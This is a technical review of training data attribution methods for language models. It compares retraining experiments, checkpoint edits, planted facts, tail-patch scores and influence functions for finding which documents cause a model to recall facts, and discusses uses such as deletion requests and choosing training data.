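| Leave out every document in turn | One per document plus one full run, for each seed | Effect of each document, given all the others | GPT-2 on 1,024 sequences, 2,550 runs (*LoRIF*) |
| Change one passage | Two per seed | Effect of that passage | 124M parameters, 2.5B tokens, 32 runs (Speck and Shepard) |
| Remove one set of documents | Two per seed | Effect of the whole set | 4.8B parameters on C4, one pair (Kandpal and colleagues) |
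| Train on random subsets | Usually 100 or more | Average effect of each document or group across subsets | 7B parameters, fine-tuned 96 times with ten groups (Heidari and colleagues) |
| Plant many facts at random | One, or two with a control model | Average effect of each number of copies | 8B parameters, 500B tokens (Wei and colleagues) |
| Combine many experiments | One, if a matching model already exists | Effect of each experiment, if they are independent | 2.7B parameters, 210B tokens; published control at 1.5B (Bordt and Pawelczyk) |
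| Difference-in-differences | None, if checkpoints and data order are public | Average effect of texts from the same part of training | 12B parameters, 207B-token corpus (Lesci and colleagues) |

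## Cheaper substitutes for full retraining

Researchers who can't afford to train a large model twice can repeat a short stretch of training with some documents changed, add documents to a model that has done most or all of its training, estimate the removal effect with a formula, or run the experiment on a smaller model. These methods measure something related to the removal effect rather than the effect itself, and their results can differ widely for facts that a model recalls reliably or that appear many times in its training data.

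### Restarting from a checkpoint

Some developers publish checkpoints from throughout pretraining, along with the order of the training data. Researchers can load a checkpoint, edit the text that came next and repeat only that part of the training. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, set out a recipe for such experiments and tried it on OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters:

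1. Choose test items. They took facts that the model first answered correctly at a particular checkpoint and also answered correctly at every later checkpoint they tested.
2. Match documents to the items. They searched the training text just before that checkpoint for documents that seemed relevant.
3. Edit the text. They swapped each matching document for an unrelated one from the next stretch of training. In over 96 percent of swaps, the two had exactly the same number of tokens.
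4. Retrain. They loaded the preceding checkpoint and trained on the edited text with the original settings.
5. Measure. They compared accuracy on the chosen items with that of models retrained on the unedited text.

The last comparison matters because exact repeats of the training gave different results, which Nadkarni and colleagues attribute to splitting the work across GPUs. The original model had answered all the chosen items correctly, but models retrained on the unedited text got only 78 to 90 percent of the multiple-choice questions right. Park and colleagues did not have this baseline on FTRACE-TREX.

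The first experiments used Wikidata facts from 12 relations, and the model chose each answer from a list. The edited stretches lasted 500 updates for the smaller model and 150 for the larger one. All fell within the first 3,150 updates, when the models were learning most of the facts.

Replacing every document that names both a fact's subject and its object changed 0.5 to 4.7 percent of the documents. Accuracy fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score for always guessing a relation's most common answer. Replacing every document that names either one completely prevented the model from learning the facts, but it changed 17 to 44 percent of the documents. Accuracy on other facts barely changed in either case, so the edits had not simply made the model worse overall. Oji and colleagues found the same pattern with Persian text.

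In one variation, the replacement documents expressed the same relation between other entities, and accuracy fell about as much as with random replacements. At this early stage of pretraining, examples of how texts usually express a relation evidently could not make up for the missing documents about the specific pair.

Nadkarni and colleagues also tested multiple-choice questions, which often have no clear subject and object to search for. They ranked documents for each question with BM25 and with DPR, which compares embeddings, and replaced the top 1,000. The table shows average accuracy over three runs, in percent. Guessing would score about 25.

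| Test and model size | Unedited text | Without BM25's documents | Without DPR's documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU, 1B | 89.8 | 76.0 | 86.0 |
| MMLU, 7B | 84.8 | 46.8 | 57.1 |
| OpenBookQA, 1B | 88.7 | 70.2 | 78.0 |
| OpenBookQA, 7B | 78.0 | 65.3 | 70.0 |
| SciQ, 1B | 89.8 | 48.3 | 59.4 |
| SciQ, 7B | 80.6 | 50.6 | 55.0 |

BM25 found documents that mattered more than DPR's in every row. It also did better when the researchers moved matching documents earlier in training. On questions that the 7-billion-parameter model would normally learn in the next stretch of training, BM25's documents raised accuracy from 12 to 59 percent on SciQ and from 14 to 54 percent on MMLU, while DPR's raised it to 50 and 32 percent. On the Wikidata facts, removing documents found by co-mention matching did at least as much damage as removing the same number found by either search method.

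All three methods were imprecise. GPT-5 judged up to 20 matched documents per item and found that only 10 to 61 percent of them, depending on the test and the method, had enough information to answer the question. DPR had the lowest rate on every test. The edits therefore removed many documents that don't state the answer, and they probably missed others that do. GPT-5's judgements are rough, since they agreed only moderately with a human annotator's.

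Even with perfect matching, this comparison would not measure the removal effect. The checkpoint had already trained on earlier text, which may have taught the model part of the fact. Training also stopped at the end of the edited stretch, so the model had no chance to learn the fact from later documents. A drop of 30 points at update 2,150 could disappear by the end of pretraining. Nadkarni and colleagues selected facts that the model learned during the stretch they edited, so the effects are probably larger than they would be for a typical fact.

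### Planting facts in a partly trained model

Researchers can also resume pretraining from a checkpoint, add documents to the training text, and track what the model learns from each exposure. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, did this with 120 passages that GPT-4 had written about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. They used OLMo checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. Forty passages appeared once, 40 appeared ten times in the same words, and 40 appeared ten times in different words, with 100 updates between exposures. Ordinary training then continued for another 1,500 updates.

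The tests asked the model to complete a sentence from the passage, a paraphrase of such a sentence, or a new sentence that required combining several statements. The gain from one exposure is

gain = highest log-probability of the answer in the next 50 updates − log-probability just before the exposure

The window is needed because the optimizer carries part of each update into later ones, so the log-probability peaks some updates after the exposure.

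Each exposure produced an immediate gain, largest for the original sentences and smallest for those that required combining statements. The first exposure helped most, and later ones added roughly equal amounts. The gain was larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion-parameter one, but it did not grow as a model trained on more text.

Chang, Park and colleagues found that the share of the gain remaining after the last exposure fell in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of training time. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model at 500 billion tokens.

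| Test | Wording of the ten exposures | Share of gain lost per tenfold increase in time (%) | Projected tokens until no gain is left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original sentence | Same | 25 | 105 billion |
| Original sentence | Varied | 21 | 234 billion |
| Paraphrase | Same | 25 | 95 billion |
| Paraphrase | Varied | 23 | 87 billion |
| Combined statements | Same | 20 | 209 billion |
| Combined statements | Varied | 15 | 759 billion |

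About 30 percent of the gain remained after 1,500 updates, according to the fitted line in the first row. The projections in the last column are much less certain. The experiment followed the models for only about 6 billion tokens after the last exposure, so the shortest projection extends the line more than tenfold.

With 128 sequences per batch, the gain in the first row would disappear after about 2.8 billion tokens, 37 times sooner than with 2,048. Batch size may not explain the whole difference, because the small-batch runs also reset the optimizer, which made the first updates unstable. Still, experiments that plant documents using small batches may overstate how quickly a large training run would forget them.

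These 2,500 updates took about three days on eight A100s. At $1.38 per GPU-hour, that costs about $800, compared with $21,000 for a pair of 8-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens. Much of the saving comes from leaving out the twin run. Chang, Park and colleagues compared each model with itself before the exposure, so the gain they measured can include the effects of ordinary training and of the other planted passages. Holding back some invented passages, as Banaei and colleagues did with their documents, would let researchers subtract the average gain from these other sources.

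Chang, Park and colleagues used their projections to explain why models struggle with rare facts. They reasoned that if a fact reappears only after the model has lost the previous gain, the gains cannot build up, however long training lasts. Later evidence suggests that a threshold on the gap between appearances is at best part of the explanation. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked which facts a model learned and forgot between checkpoints 20,000 updates apart. The model learned 8 percent of the facts whose subject and answer appeared together only 1 to 10 times in that interval, and forgot 5.2 percent of those whose subject and answer appeared together more than 1,000 times.

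Models may also forget less than their answers suggest. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers trained models on one new fact after another. After twenty facts, the models answered some questions about earlier facts wrongly, but their log-probabilities still showed traces of those facts. Changing the training data for later facts affected retention more than changing the data for the original fact. The effect of removing a document can therefore depend heavily on unrelated text.

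### One extra training step

The cheapest intervention on the model is a single update. The tail-patch score is the change in an answer's probability after one extra training step on a document, starting from the finished model:

tail-patch score = probability after the step − probability before it

Chang and colleagues used this score to evaluate TrackStar because retraining their 8-billion-parameter model without each set of documents was not feasible. They tested 5,415 facts and averaged the score over each method's ten top-ranked documents. The table gives the results in percentage points.

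| Documents | T-REx, all facts | T-REx, facts the model got right | T-REx, facts the model got wrong | C4, all facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences labelled as entailing the fact | 0.52 | 0.32 | 1.10 | – |
| BM25 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Gecko (text embeddings) | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 0.90 | 0.69 | 1.42 | 2.11 |

TrackStar's documents raised the probability by more than twice as much as BM25's in both collections. They also raised it more than the sentences labelled as stating the fact. The comparison over ten documents is uneven because a fact had only 2.5 such sentences on average. But TrackStar still scored highest when Chang and colleagues used only one document per fact, with 1.90 against 0.89 for the labelled sentences and 0.81 for BM25.

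Gradient methods don't automatically do well on the tail-patch test, though it may favour them because they predict the result of a small update, which is what the score measures. When Chang and colleagues ranked C4 passages by a simpler gradient score that did not scale gradients to unit length, the top documents raised the probability by only 0.04 points. Many of them were long, irrelevant passages with large gradients.

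A more serious problem is that a document can have a high tail-patch score without having contributed to what the model learned. Chang and colleagues trained the model on C4, not on the T-REx sentences, so a T-REx sentence can score well even if it wasn't in the training data. A document can also score well if the model was trained on it early in pretraining and then forgot it, although removing that document would have changed nothing.

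The opposite error affects well-known facts. For a small change in log-odds,

change in probability ≈ p(1 − p) × change in log-odds

A training step that raises the log-odds by 0.1 raises the probability by about 2.5 percentage points if it starts at 0.5, but by only about 0.1 points if it starts at 0.99. The step itself may also be smaller, because the gradient of the standard loss shrinks as the model gets better at predicting the document. Suppose ten documents taught a model a fact so well that it gives the answer a probability of 0.99. Removing all ten might bring the probability close to zero, but an extra step on any of them can't add more than 1 point.

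The scores in the table fit this account, since every method's documents had a smaller effect on facts that the model already got right. Measuring the change in log-odds would correct for the factor p(1 − p), but not for the smaller gradient. No correction to the score would show what the model would have known without the documents.

The extra training step in the tail-patch test also exaggerates a single document's influence in some ways. The test updates the model on that document alone and measures the result immediately, whereas in pretraining each document shared an update with about a thousand other sequences and its effect then had time to fade. The score is therefore better for comparing documents on one fact than for estimating how large an effect removing a document would have.

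### Influence functions and leave-one-out

An influence function estimates the effect of removing a document without any further training. It starts from the effect of giving the document slightly less weight and extrapolates to removing it altogether:

change in loss on the query ≈ (1/N) × g(query)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(document)

Here N is the number of training documents and g is a gradient at the finished model. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by H⁻¹ therefore gives more weight to directions in which the parameters can move with little change in the loss. A positive result means the model would predict the answer less well without the document.

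The formula works well for logistic regression with regularization, where training has a single best solution. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that it does not predict the results of leave-one-out retraining in neural networks. They traced most of the mismatch to three differences between the formula and retraining:

- The formula describes how the finished model would change, but retraining starts again from the initial parameters and may reach a different solution.
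- To make the calculation stable, researchers add a damping term to H, which has the effect of keeping the parameters close to where they were.
- The formula assumes that training has reached its best solution. In practice developers stop earlier, so further training would change the model even with no document removed.

Two other sources of error, the linear approximation and the approximate calculation of H⁻¹, were much smaller in most networks.

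Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions give good answers to another question, which they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It asks how the finished model would change if its loss on one document had to rise while its other predictions and its parameters stayed as close as possible to their current values. The new parameters minimise

change in predictions on the training data + (λ/2) × (distance from the finished parameters)² − ε × loss on the document

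where λ sets the penalty for moving the parameters and ε is the weight taken away from the document. The table shows how well influence functions ranked the effects of deleting random training images of handwritten digits, as Spearman correlations.

| Network | Retraining from the initial parameters | Retraining from the finished model | PBRF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
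| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The correlations with full retraining are all close to zero. Noise may be partly responsible, because each network had only 20 deletions, with one training run each. *LoRIF* reports higher correlations after averaging over 50 seeds. Bae and colleagues also tested a small two-layer language model and found that the largest source of mismatch was stopping training before reaching the best solution. Language models rarely reach that solution in training. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) likewise treats the PBRF as what influence functions approximate.

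Bae and colleagues propose the PBRF as an alternative gold standard, since it can identify mislabelled examples and is easier to compute than retraining. It is less suitable for asking where a model learned a fact. Suppose document A helped the model predict many other texts about Dante. Retraining without A could make all those predictions worse, but the PBRF penalises such changes, so it can miss what A contributed indirectly. A score can therefore match the PBRF perfectly and still poorly predict the effect of removing a document. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that "an estimate for one action does not license another", whether the action is removing, reweighting or replacing data.

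Some newer methods follow the training run instead of relying on the finished model. MAGIC, by Ilyas and Engstrom, works backwards through every update to calculate exactly how the final output depends on each document's weight. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), the result predicts the effect of changing the training data almost perfectly, though the comparison is with a rerun that uses the same seed. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) cautions that the scores describe only the run they come from and that the rankings may not hold for another seed. MAGIC therefore estimates the effect for a fixed seed rather than the average effect over seeds.

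MAGIC also takes a lot of compute. For a run of T updates, it needs T + T log T training steps. With 10,000 updates and logarithms to base 2, that is about 143,000 steps, or 14 times the original run, and each query needs its own backward pass. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* proposes ways to estimate scores for many queries from a limited number of passes. For one document and one fact, retraining without the document would take less compute than MAGIC. MAGIC saves compute when researchers want scores for many documents.

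Methods that avoid this computation still predict the effects of retraining much less well. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports an LDS of 0.11 for its method on a fine-tuned 14-million-parameter language model, even after a wide search for good settings. EK-FAC and a gradient similarity score did better on the same test. But a method can be useful without predicting individual effects accurately. On FTRACE-TREX, Yu and colleagues lowered accuracy much more by removing the documents EK-FAC ranked highest than by removing the labelled proponents.

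### Small models in place of large ones

Full retraining is practical for a small model, so researchers could measure removal effects in a small model and assume that they hold for a larger one. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested a broader version of this assumption in *Small-to-Large Generalization*. They trained language models of several sizes on ten collections of text and checked whether the collections that gave small models a low loss did the same for a model with 760 million parameters.

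The small models generally predicted the large model's results. The losses of a 57-million-parameter model correlated highly with those of the large one, although its training took 175 times less compute. This sometimes held even when the small model's answers were no better than guesses. The smallest model, with 40 million parameters, was a good guide on four of the six tests but not on SQuAD and TriviaQA. The TriviaQA result is a bad sign for fact attribution because that test is the most like fact recall. Results for individual SQuAD questions also carried over less reliably than those for most questions in HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning.

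Swapping one text collection for another is a far larger change than removing the documents behind one fact. Khaddaj and colleagues tested attribution scores for individual training examples, but only with image classifiers. On ImageNet, scores computed from a model 1,000 times smaller predicted the large model's outputs almost as well as scores computed from the large model itself (an LDS of 0.19 versus 0.21). Both figures are low, so a more accurate method might reveal differences between the models that this one missed.

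Matlin and colleagues describe evidence from language models, though it concerns toxic text rather than facts. Researchers used influence scores from a 160-million-parameter model to select words that encouraged toxic output, then suppressed those words when training models with up to 1 billion parameters. Toxicity fell in the larger models too. All the models trained on the same text, so the result doesn't show whether the method would work on a different corpus.

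For facts, *Rewriting History* gives a rough comparison between a 1-billion-parameter model and a larger one. Removing the documents found by BM25 did more damage than removing those found by DPR in both models, so the smaller model's results correctly showed which search method would matter more. They were not a reliable measure of how large the effect would be. Removing BM25's documents lowered MMLU accuracy by 14 points in the smaller model and 38 in the larger one, but it lowered SciQ accuracy by 42 points in the smaller model and 30 in the larger one. The two models also differed in the length of the edited stretch and in which questions they had learned, so size alone may not explain these differences.

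Other findings suggest that removal effects change with model size. Chang, Park and colleagues found larger gains per exposure in the larger model, and Lesci and colleagues found that larger models retained more of their training text. A large model may therefore retain a document that a small one does not, in which case removing the document would have a substantial effect on the large model and none on the small one.

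Hubble's published models would allow a more direct test, because both sizes were trained on the same planted texts. Researchers could check whether the facts the smaller model learned are also the ones the larger model recalls best.

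## What causal labels add to co-mention labels

Co-mention and entailment labels depend only on a document's text, while a causal label depends on how a model's recall changes when researchers train with and without the document. Even a shortened retraining experiment takes far more work than a text search, and causal labels often agree with the text-based ones, so the case for retraining depends on the documents where they differ.

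### Four kinds of document

| States the fact? | Affects recall? | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | The only CATT document about a made-up function. With one document per function, the model answered 88.5 percent of questions correctly. |
| Yes | Not measurably | The only CATT document about a sorting rule. With one document per rule, the model scored 55 percent, and guessing would give 50. |
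| No | Yes | A *DATE-LM* example that places the origin of caciocavallo in Canada. A model trained on such examples answered that Pietro Ferrero died in Canada. |
| No | Not measurably | A random Persian sentence that names none of the people, places or things in the test. |

Both CATT documents are correct under an entailment key, but only the one about the function is correct under a causal key. An entailment key lists no documents for the answer about Ferrero, although the altered examples caused it. A co-mention key is looser than an entailment key because it would label even a page that reviews a book about Dante and a hotel in Florence as correct for Dante's birthplace.

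A document can change from one kind to another when the rest of the corpus changes. The model learned almost nothing from a document about a sorting rule by itself, but that document may have helped as one of 50. The document about the function was usually enough alone, but it would add nothing measurable to a corpus with five others like it.

The evidence on the altered examples and the Persian sentences applies only to each group as a whole, so some of the random Persian sentences may have helped slightly and others may have done harm.

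### Influential documents that don't state the fact

A text search is least likely to find documents that affect recall without stating the fact. Chang and colleagues looked for such documents among the ten that TrackStar ranked highest in C4 for each of 5,415 facts. They used an entailment model to identify the documents that state the fact, then sorted the rest by whether they name both entities, one or neither. They also counted partial matches, such as a shared first name.

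The mix of top-ranked documents depended on how often the two entities appear together in C4. When they appeared together in 100 to 1,000 documents, close to 40 percent of the top-ranked documents stated the fact, roughly another 40 percent at least partly matched one of the entities, and about a fifth matched neither. Partial matches were more common for rarer facts.

For facts with more than 10,000 co-mention documents, the shares that stated the fact or named its entities fell. Some of these facts make little sense as questions, such as which country "City" is in. The model may also have learned very common facts so early that, by the end of training, the gradients were too small to identify the sources of those facts.

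The table shows some of TrackStar's top results.

| Query and answer | Top-ranked document | Possible contribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa | Profile of Alemayehu G. Mariam, a professor in California who writes about Ethiopian politics | Links the first name to Ethiopia |
| Lars Johansson speaks Swedish | Family history note on Lars Johan Larsson, born in 1849 | Contains similar names |
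| Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema's native language was Dutch | Family history entry that says he was born in Amsterdam | Gives a birthplace that suggests the language |
| Disneyland is named after Walt Disney | Page that says Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw | Shows that places can take their names from people |
| Cadillac was formed in Detroit | Notice for a gaming podcast | None that is obvious |

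A model that has learned nothing about Alemayehu Shumye could still predict Addis Ababa from his first name, and an accuracy test would count that correct answer as recall. Across all the facts, 62 percent of the top-ranked documents at least partly matched the answer. Chang and colleagues suggest that such documents can make the model more likely to give that answer in general.

TrackStar only estimates influence, and its result for Cadillac looks like a mistake. The tail-patch results support its rankings on average but do not confirm every entry. Chang and colleagues did not retrain without these documents, so the contributions in the table are plausible guesses.

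Park and colleagues tested models that match pictures to captions. For each of 100 test pairs, they removed 400 training pairs, less than 0.5 percent of the data, and retrained from scratch. The model's similarity score for the test picture and its caption fell by 0.36 on average when TRAK chose the pairs to remove, and by 0.11 when they removed the pairs most similar to the test pair. The training examples that affected the score most were therefore not always the ones that looked most relevant. In one case, the most similar training pictures all showed giraffes, while TRAK's choices had the phrase "a couple of animals" in their captions and did not always show giraffes.

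### The gap narrows in larger models

Chang and colleagues compared models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. For larger models and later in training, TrackStar gave higher ranks to documents that state the fact. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable models rely more on text that states a fact.

If they are right, text labels will become better substitutes for causal labels as models improve. Model size might also partly explain why text labels performed poorly on FTRACE-TREX, because both removal experiments there used a model with only 300 million parameters.

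The trend could also appear because larger models know more of the test facts, even if they learn each fact in the same way. The smallest model recalled 16.3 percent of the facts in the full collection and the largest recalled 32.4 percent. When a model doesn't know a fact, the documents that favour the right answer probably support a guess. Another possibility is that TrackStar works better on larger models.

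The gap was still wide at 8 billion parameters. For 51.5 percent of facts, TrackStar's top ten results from C4 included a document that states the fact. The figure for BM25 was 84.5 percent.

### What retraining adds

Retraining can show that a co-mention label is wrong for a particular model. For example, Oji and colleagues tested places of death that their model had hardly learned from the full corpus. A co-mention label would have listed sources for knowledge the model didn't have.

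Retraining also measures the size of an effect. Oji and colleagues looked at facts that their models answered correctly in English and grouped them by how often the subject appeared in the English training text. For subjects with between 1 million and 10 million English mentions, deleting every Persian sentence about the subject lowered accuracy in Persian from 82 to 51 percent. The text labels on the deleted sentences would have been the same if accuracy had fallen by 3 points instead of 31.

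The most important advantage of retraining is that it tests what attribution methods are supposed to predict, which is how training documents affect the model. A method can score poorly against co-mention labels because it chose documents that affect the model but aren't labelled. On FTRACE-TREX, gradient methods matched the labels much less well than BM25 did, but removing the documents the gradient methods chose could lower accuracy far more than removing the labelled ones.

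Researchers can also use retraining to study behaviour that no document states, where an entailment search would have no statement to look for. Nadkarni and colleagues asked models which person a pronoun referred to in sentences with two professions, such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." The models did better when the pronoun fitted the stereotype for the profession. Nadkarni and colleagues then swapped the gender of pronouns in training documents that mention the professions and repeated that part of training. The difference in accuracy shrank in both the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models.

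### What text labels do better

Park and colleagues distinguish fact tracing, which finds a source that supports what a model wrote, from behaviour tracing, which finds the training data that caused the model to write it. A web search can be enough for fact tracing, but behaviour tracing has to take the model into account.

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) makes a similar distinction between corroborative sources, which support a statement and can come from anywhere, and contributive sources, which must come from the training data. If two models give the same answer, the same corroborative sources support both, but the contributive sources may differ.

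Entailment labels are also easy to check. A reader can see in a minute whether a page says that Dante was born in Florence, but nobody could tell by reading the page about Gerlaw City whether it helped a model answer a question about Disneyland.

Text labels also require much less compute and storage. Researchers can label a corpus once and use the labels for every model trained on it, whereas a new corpus or training recipe may require new causal labels. Even TrackStar, which doesn't retrain models, stores 87 terabytes of gradients for C4.

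These advantages apply more to entailment labels than to co-mention labels. Kandpal and colleagues checked a sample of co-mention documents, and only a third had enough information to answer the question. Co-mention is better suited to a first search, followed by a check of what each document says.

Problems arise when researchers use one kind of label to answer the question that the other kind is meant to answer. FTRACE-TREX presents its labels as ground truth for where a model learned a fact. Li and colleagues are more careful about FakeWiki and warn that a high rank is "not a definitive causal claim about model training or generation".

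### Objections to the causal key

A document's causal label, unlike its text label, can change with the training recipe and the rest of the corpus. It should reflect both when the question is about an existing model. Oji and colleagues deleted every Persian sentence about their test subjects, then looked at the facts that the model still got right in English. The model got 41.5 percent of these facts right in Persian when the subject was globally famous, but only 25 percent when the subject was Persian. The famous subjects had a median of 196,000 mentions in the English training text, and the Persian subjects had a median of 284. Whether a model can answer in Persian without the Persian sentences depends partly on what it learned in English. A causal key should therefore specify the corpus and recipe.

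Another objection is that a causal key gives credit to generic text. Sentences that teach a model how to answer questions about birthplaces will affect recall of Dante's birthplace, as will much of the text from which it learned English. These are real causes, but they are rarely what someone looking for a source wants. Researchers can remove much of the generic effect by subtracting the fall on similar facts:

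specific effect = fall on the chosen facts − fall on other facts with the same relation

Yu and colleagues got their largest fall in accuracy by removing the documents chosen by EK-FAC with negative log-odds and only the ten highest-scoring tokens. Accuracy fell by 46 points on the chosen facts and 13.9 on others with the same relation, so about 32 points of the fall were specific to the chosen facts. Removing the labelled documents lowered accuracy by 9 and 1.1 points respectively, a specific effect of about 8 points. Generic text therefore doesn't explain most of the difference between the two removals, although the subtraction would miss text that helps only with certain kinds of name. Comparing facts about people with similar names would be a stricter test.

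Attribution methods can also correct for generic text. TrackStar gives less weight to gradient directions that are common to the test questions. Before Chang and colleagues made this change, many of its top documents resembled only the question's format. Afterwards, it gave higher ranks to documents that state the fact. Its tail-patch score did not fall, so it did not lose influential documents by focusing on specific text.

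Causal labels also provide little information about the effect of one copy among many. Researchers can remove the copies as a group and then vary how many remain, but this doesn't determine how to divide credit among a thousand publishers. Co-mention labels don't determine that either, because every page that states the fact gets the same label.

The objection about planted facts is harder to answer. A text in Hubble has at most 256 copies, while most of the famous subjects in Oji and colleagues' test have far more English mentions. Mentions of a person are not statements of a particular fact, so the counts aren't directly comparable, but a natural fact can have much more related text than a planted one. Results from planted facts are best treated as predictions to test on natural ones. When Yu and colleagues tested their two improvements to attribution on natural facts, only one clearly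 carried over.

### Usefulness as a rival standard

In November 2026, Matlin and colleagues proposed judging attribution by whether it helps developers choose pretraining data. A ranking of documents applies to the training run it was computed for, so they want researchers to study such rankings, identify a property that makes documents useful, and turn it into a selection rule that works on new text. The rule would have to beat methods that need less compute to select documents, such as filtering them by how well a model predicts them. Each approach would get the same total compute, including any used to find the rule.

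They argue that a document's past contribution is a poor guide to its future value. A model may have nothing more to learn from a document that once taught it a great deal. Another document may become useful only after the model has learned something else first. They write the value of a change to the data as

Δ_f(a | θₜ, w, Bₜ)

This is the change in a measure f, such as recall, caused by a data change a. It depends on the current model θₜ, the training data mix w and the remaining training budget Bₜ.

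Their main example is the research on toxic text, where suppressing selected words during training made models much less toxic. Removing whole documents had worked badly. Removing the 10 percent of documents ranked highest for influence lowered toxicity by at most 10 percent. Removing half of the documents lowered it by 33 percent but worsened perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts text, by 21 percent. The researchers got better results after they examined the rankings and found that common function words and isolated odd words were distorting the document scores.

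Matlin and colleagues report no new experiments, but they say their position fails if rules derived from attribution do not beat the less compute-intensive methods on new text with equal compute.

Usefulness is a sensible standard for developers choosing data, but it can't replace the causal standard. An attribution method could correctly identify every document that taught a model a falsehood and still be a worse way to choose data than a simple filter that doesn't identify sources at all. Matlin and colleagues themselves list past contribution and the benefit of a data change as separate claims that need different evidence, and they note that a successful change does not confirm the explanation that led to it.

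### Which label for which use

Someone checking a source needs entailment labels. In practice, the hard part is finding the right document when the question doesn't resemble it. On FakeWiki, Li and colleagues' best method put a correct document in its top ten for 77.2 percent of answers to direct questions, but for only 17.7 percent when the questions were rewritten indirectly.

Handling a deletion request requires both kinds of label. If a person asks a developer to delete every document about them, the developer first has to find those documents by their content, whether or not they affected the model. Checking that the documents' influence is gone then takes causal labels, and the natural reference is a model retrained without those documents.

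*Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) defends this reference but points out that the retrained model's behavior may surprise the person who requested the deletion. The model can still reveal the information if the remaining data contains it, and may invent a plausible answer if it doesn't. Deletion alone doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse questions about the information, so a developer who wants refusals has to train the model to give them.

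Correcting a model's false belief calls for causal labels, because the aim is to change its answer. *DATE-LM* describes a direct test with altered facts, in which researchers removed the ten highest-ranked training examples for each entity and retrained the model. The retrained models repeated the altered facts less often when attribution methods, rather than simpler baselines, had chosen the examples to remove.

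Searching for pages that state the falsehood is still a good first step, but there may be none. Chang and colleagues examined 1,592 questions that their largest model got wrong. TrackStar's top ten documents included one that supported the model's answer for only 28.5 percent of these questions, and many of those answers were arguably right, such as calling Ricky Gervais an actor where the benchmark expected "comedian". Most of the other documents matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests that the model had guessed. In that case, adding documents that state the right answer may work better than deleting anything. Nadkarni and colleagues' experiments with moving relevant documents earlier in training suggest that adding them can help.

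Developers choosing training data need to know what a document would add to the next stage of training, which neither a text label nor a past removal effect measures. They can test this by training briefly from the current checkpoint with and without the candidate documents, and comparing the result with that of a filter that needs less compute, giving both methods the same total compute.
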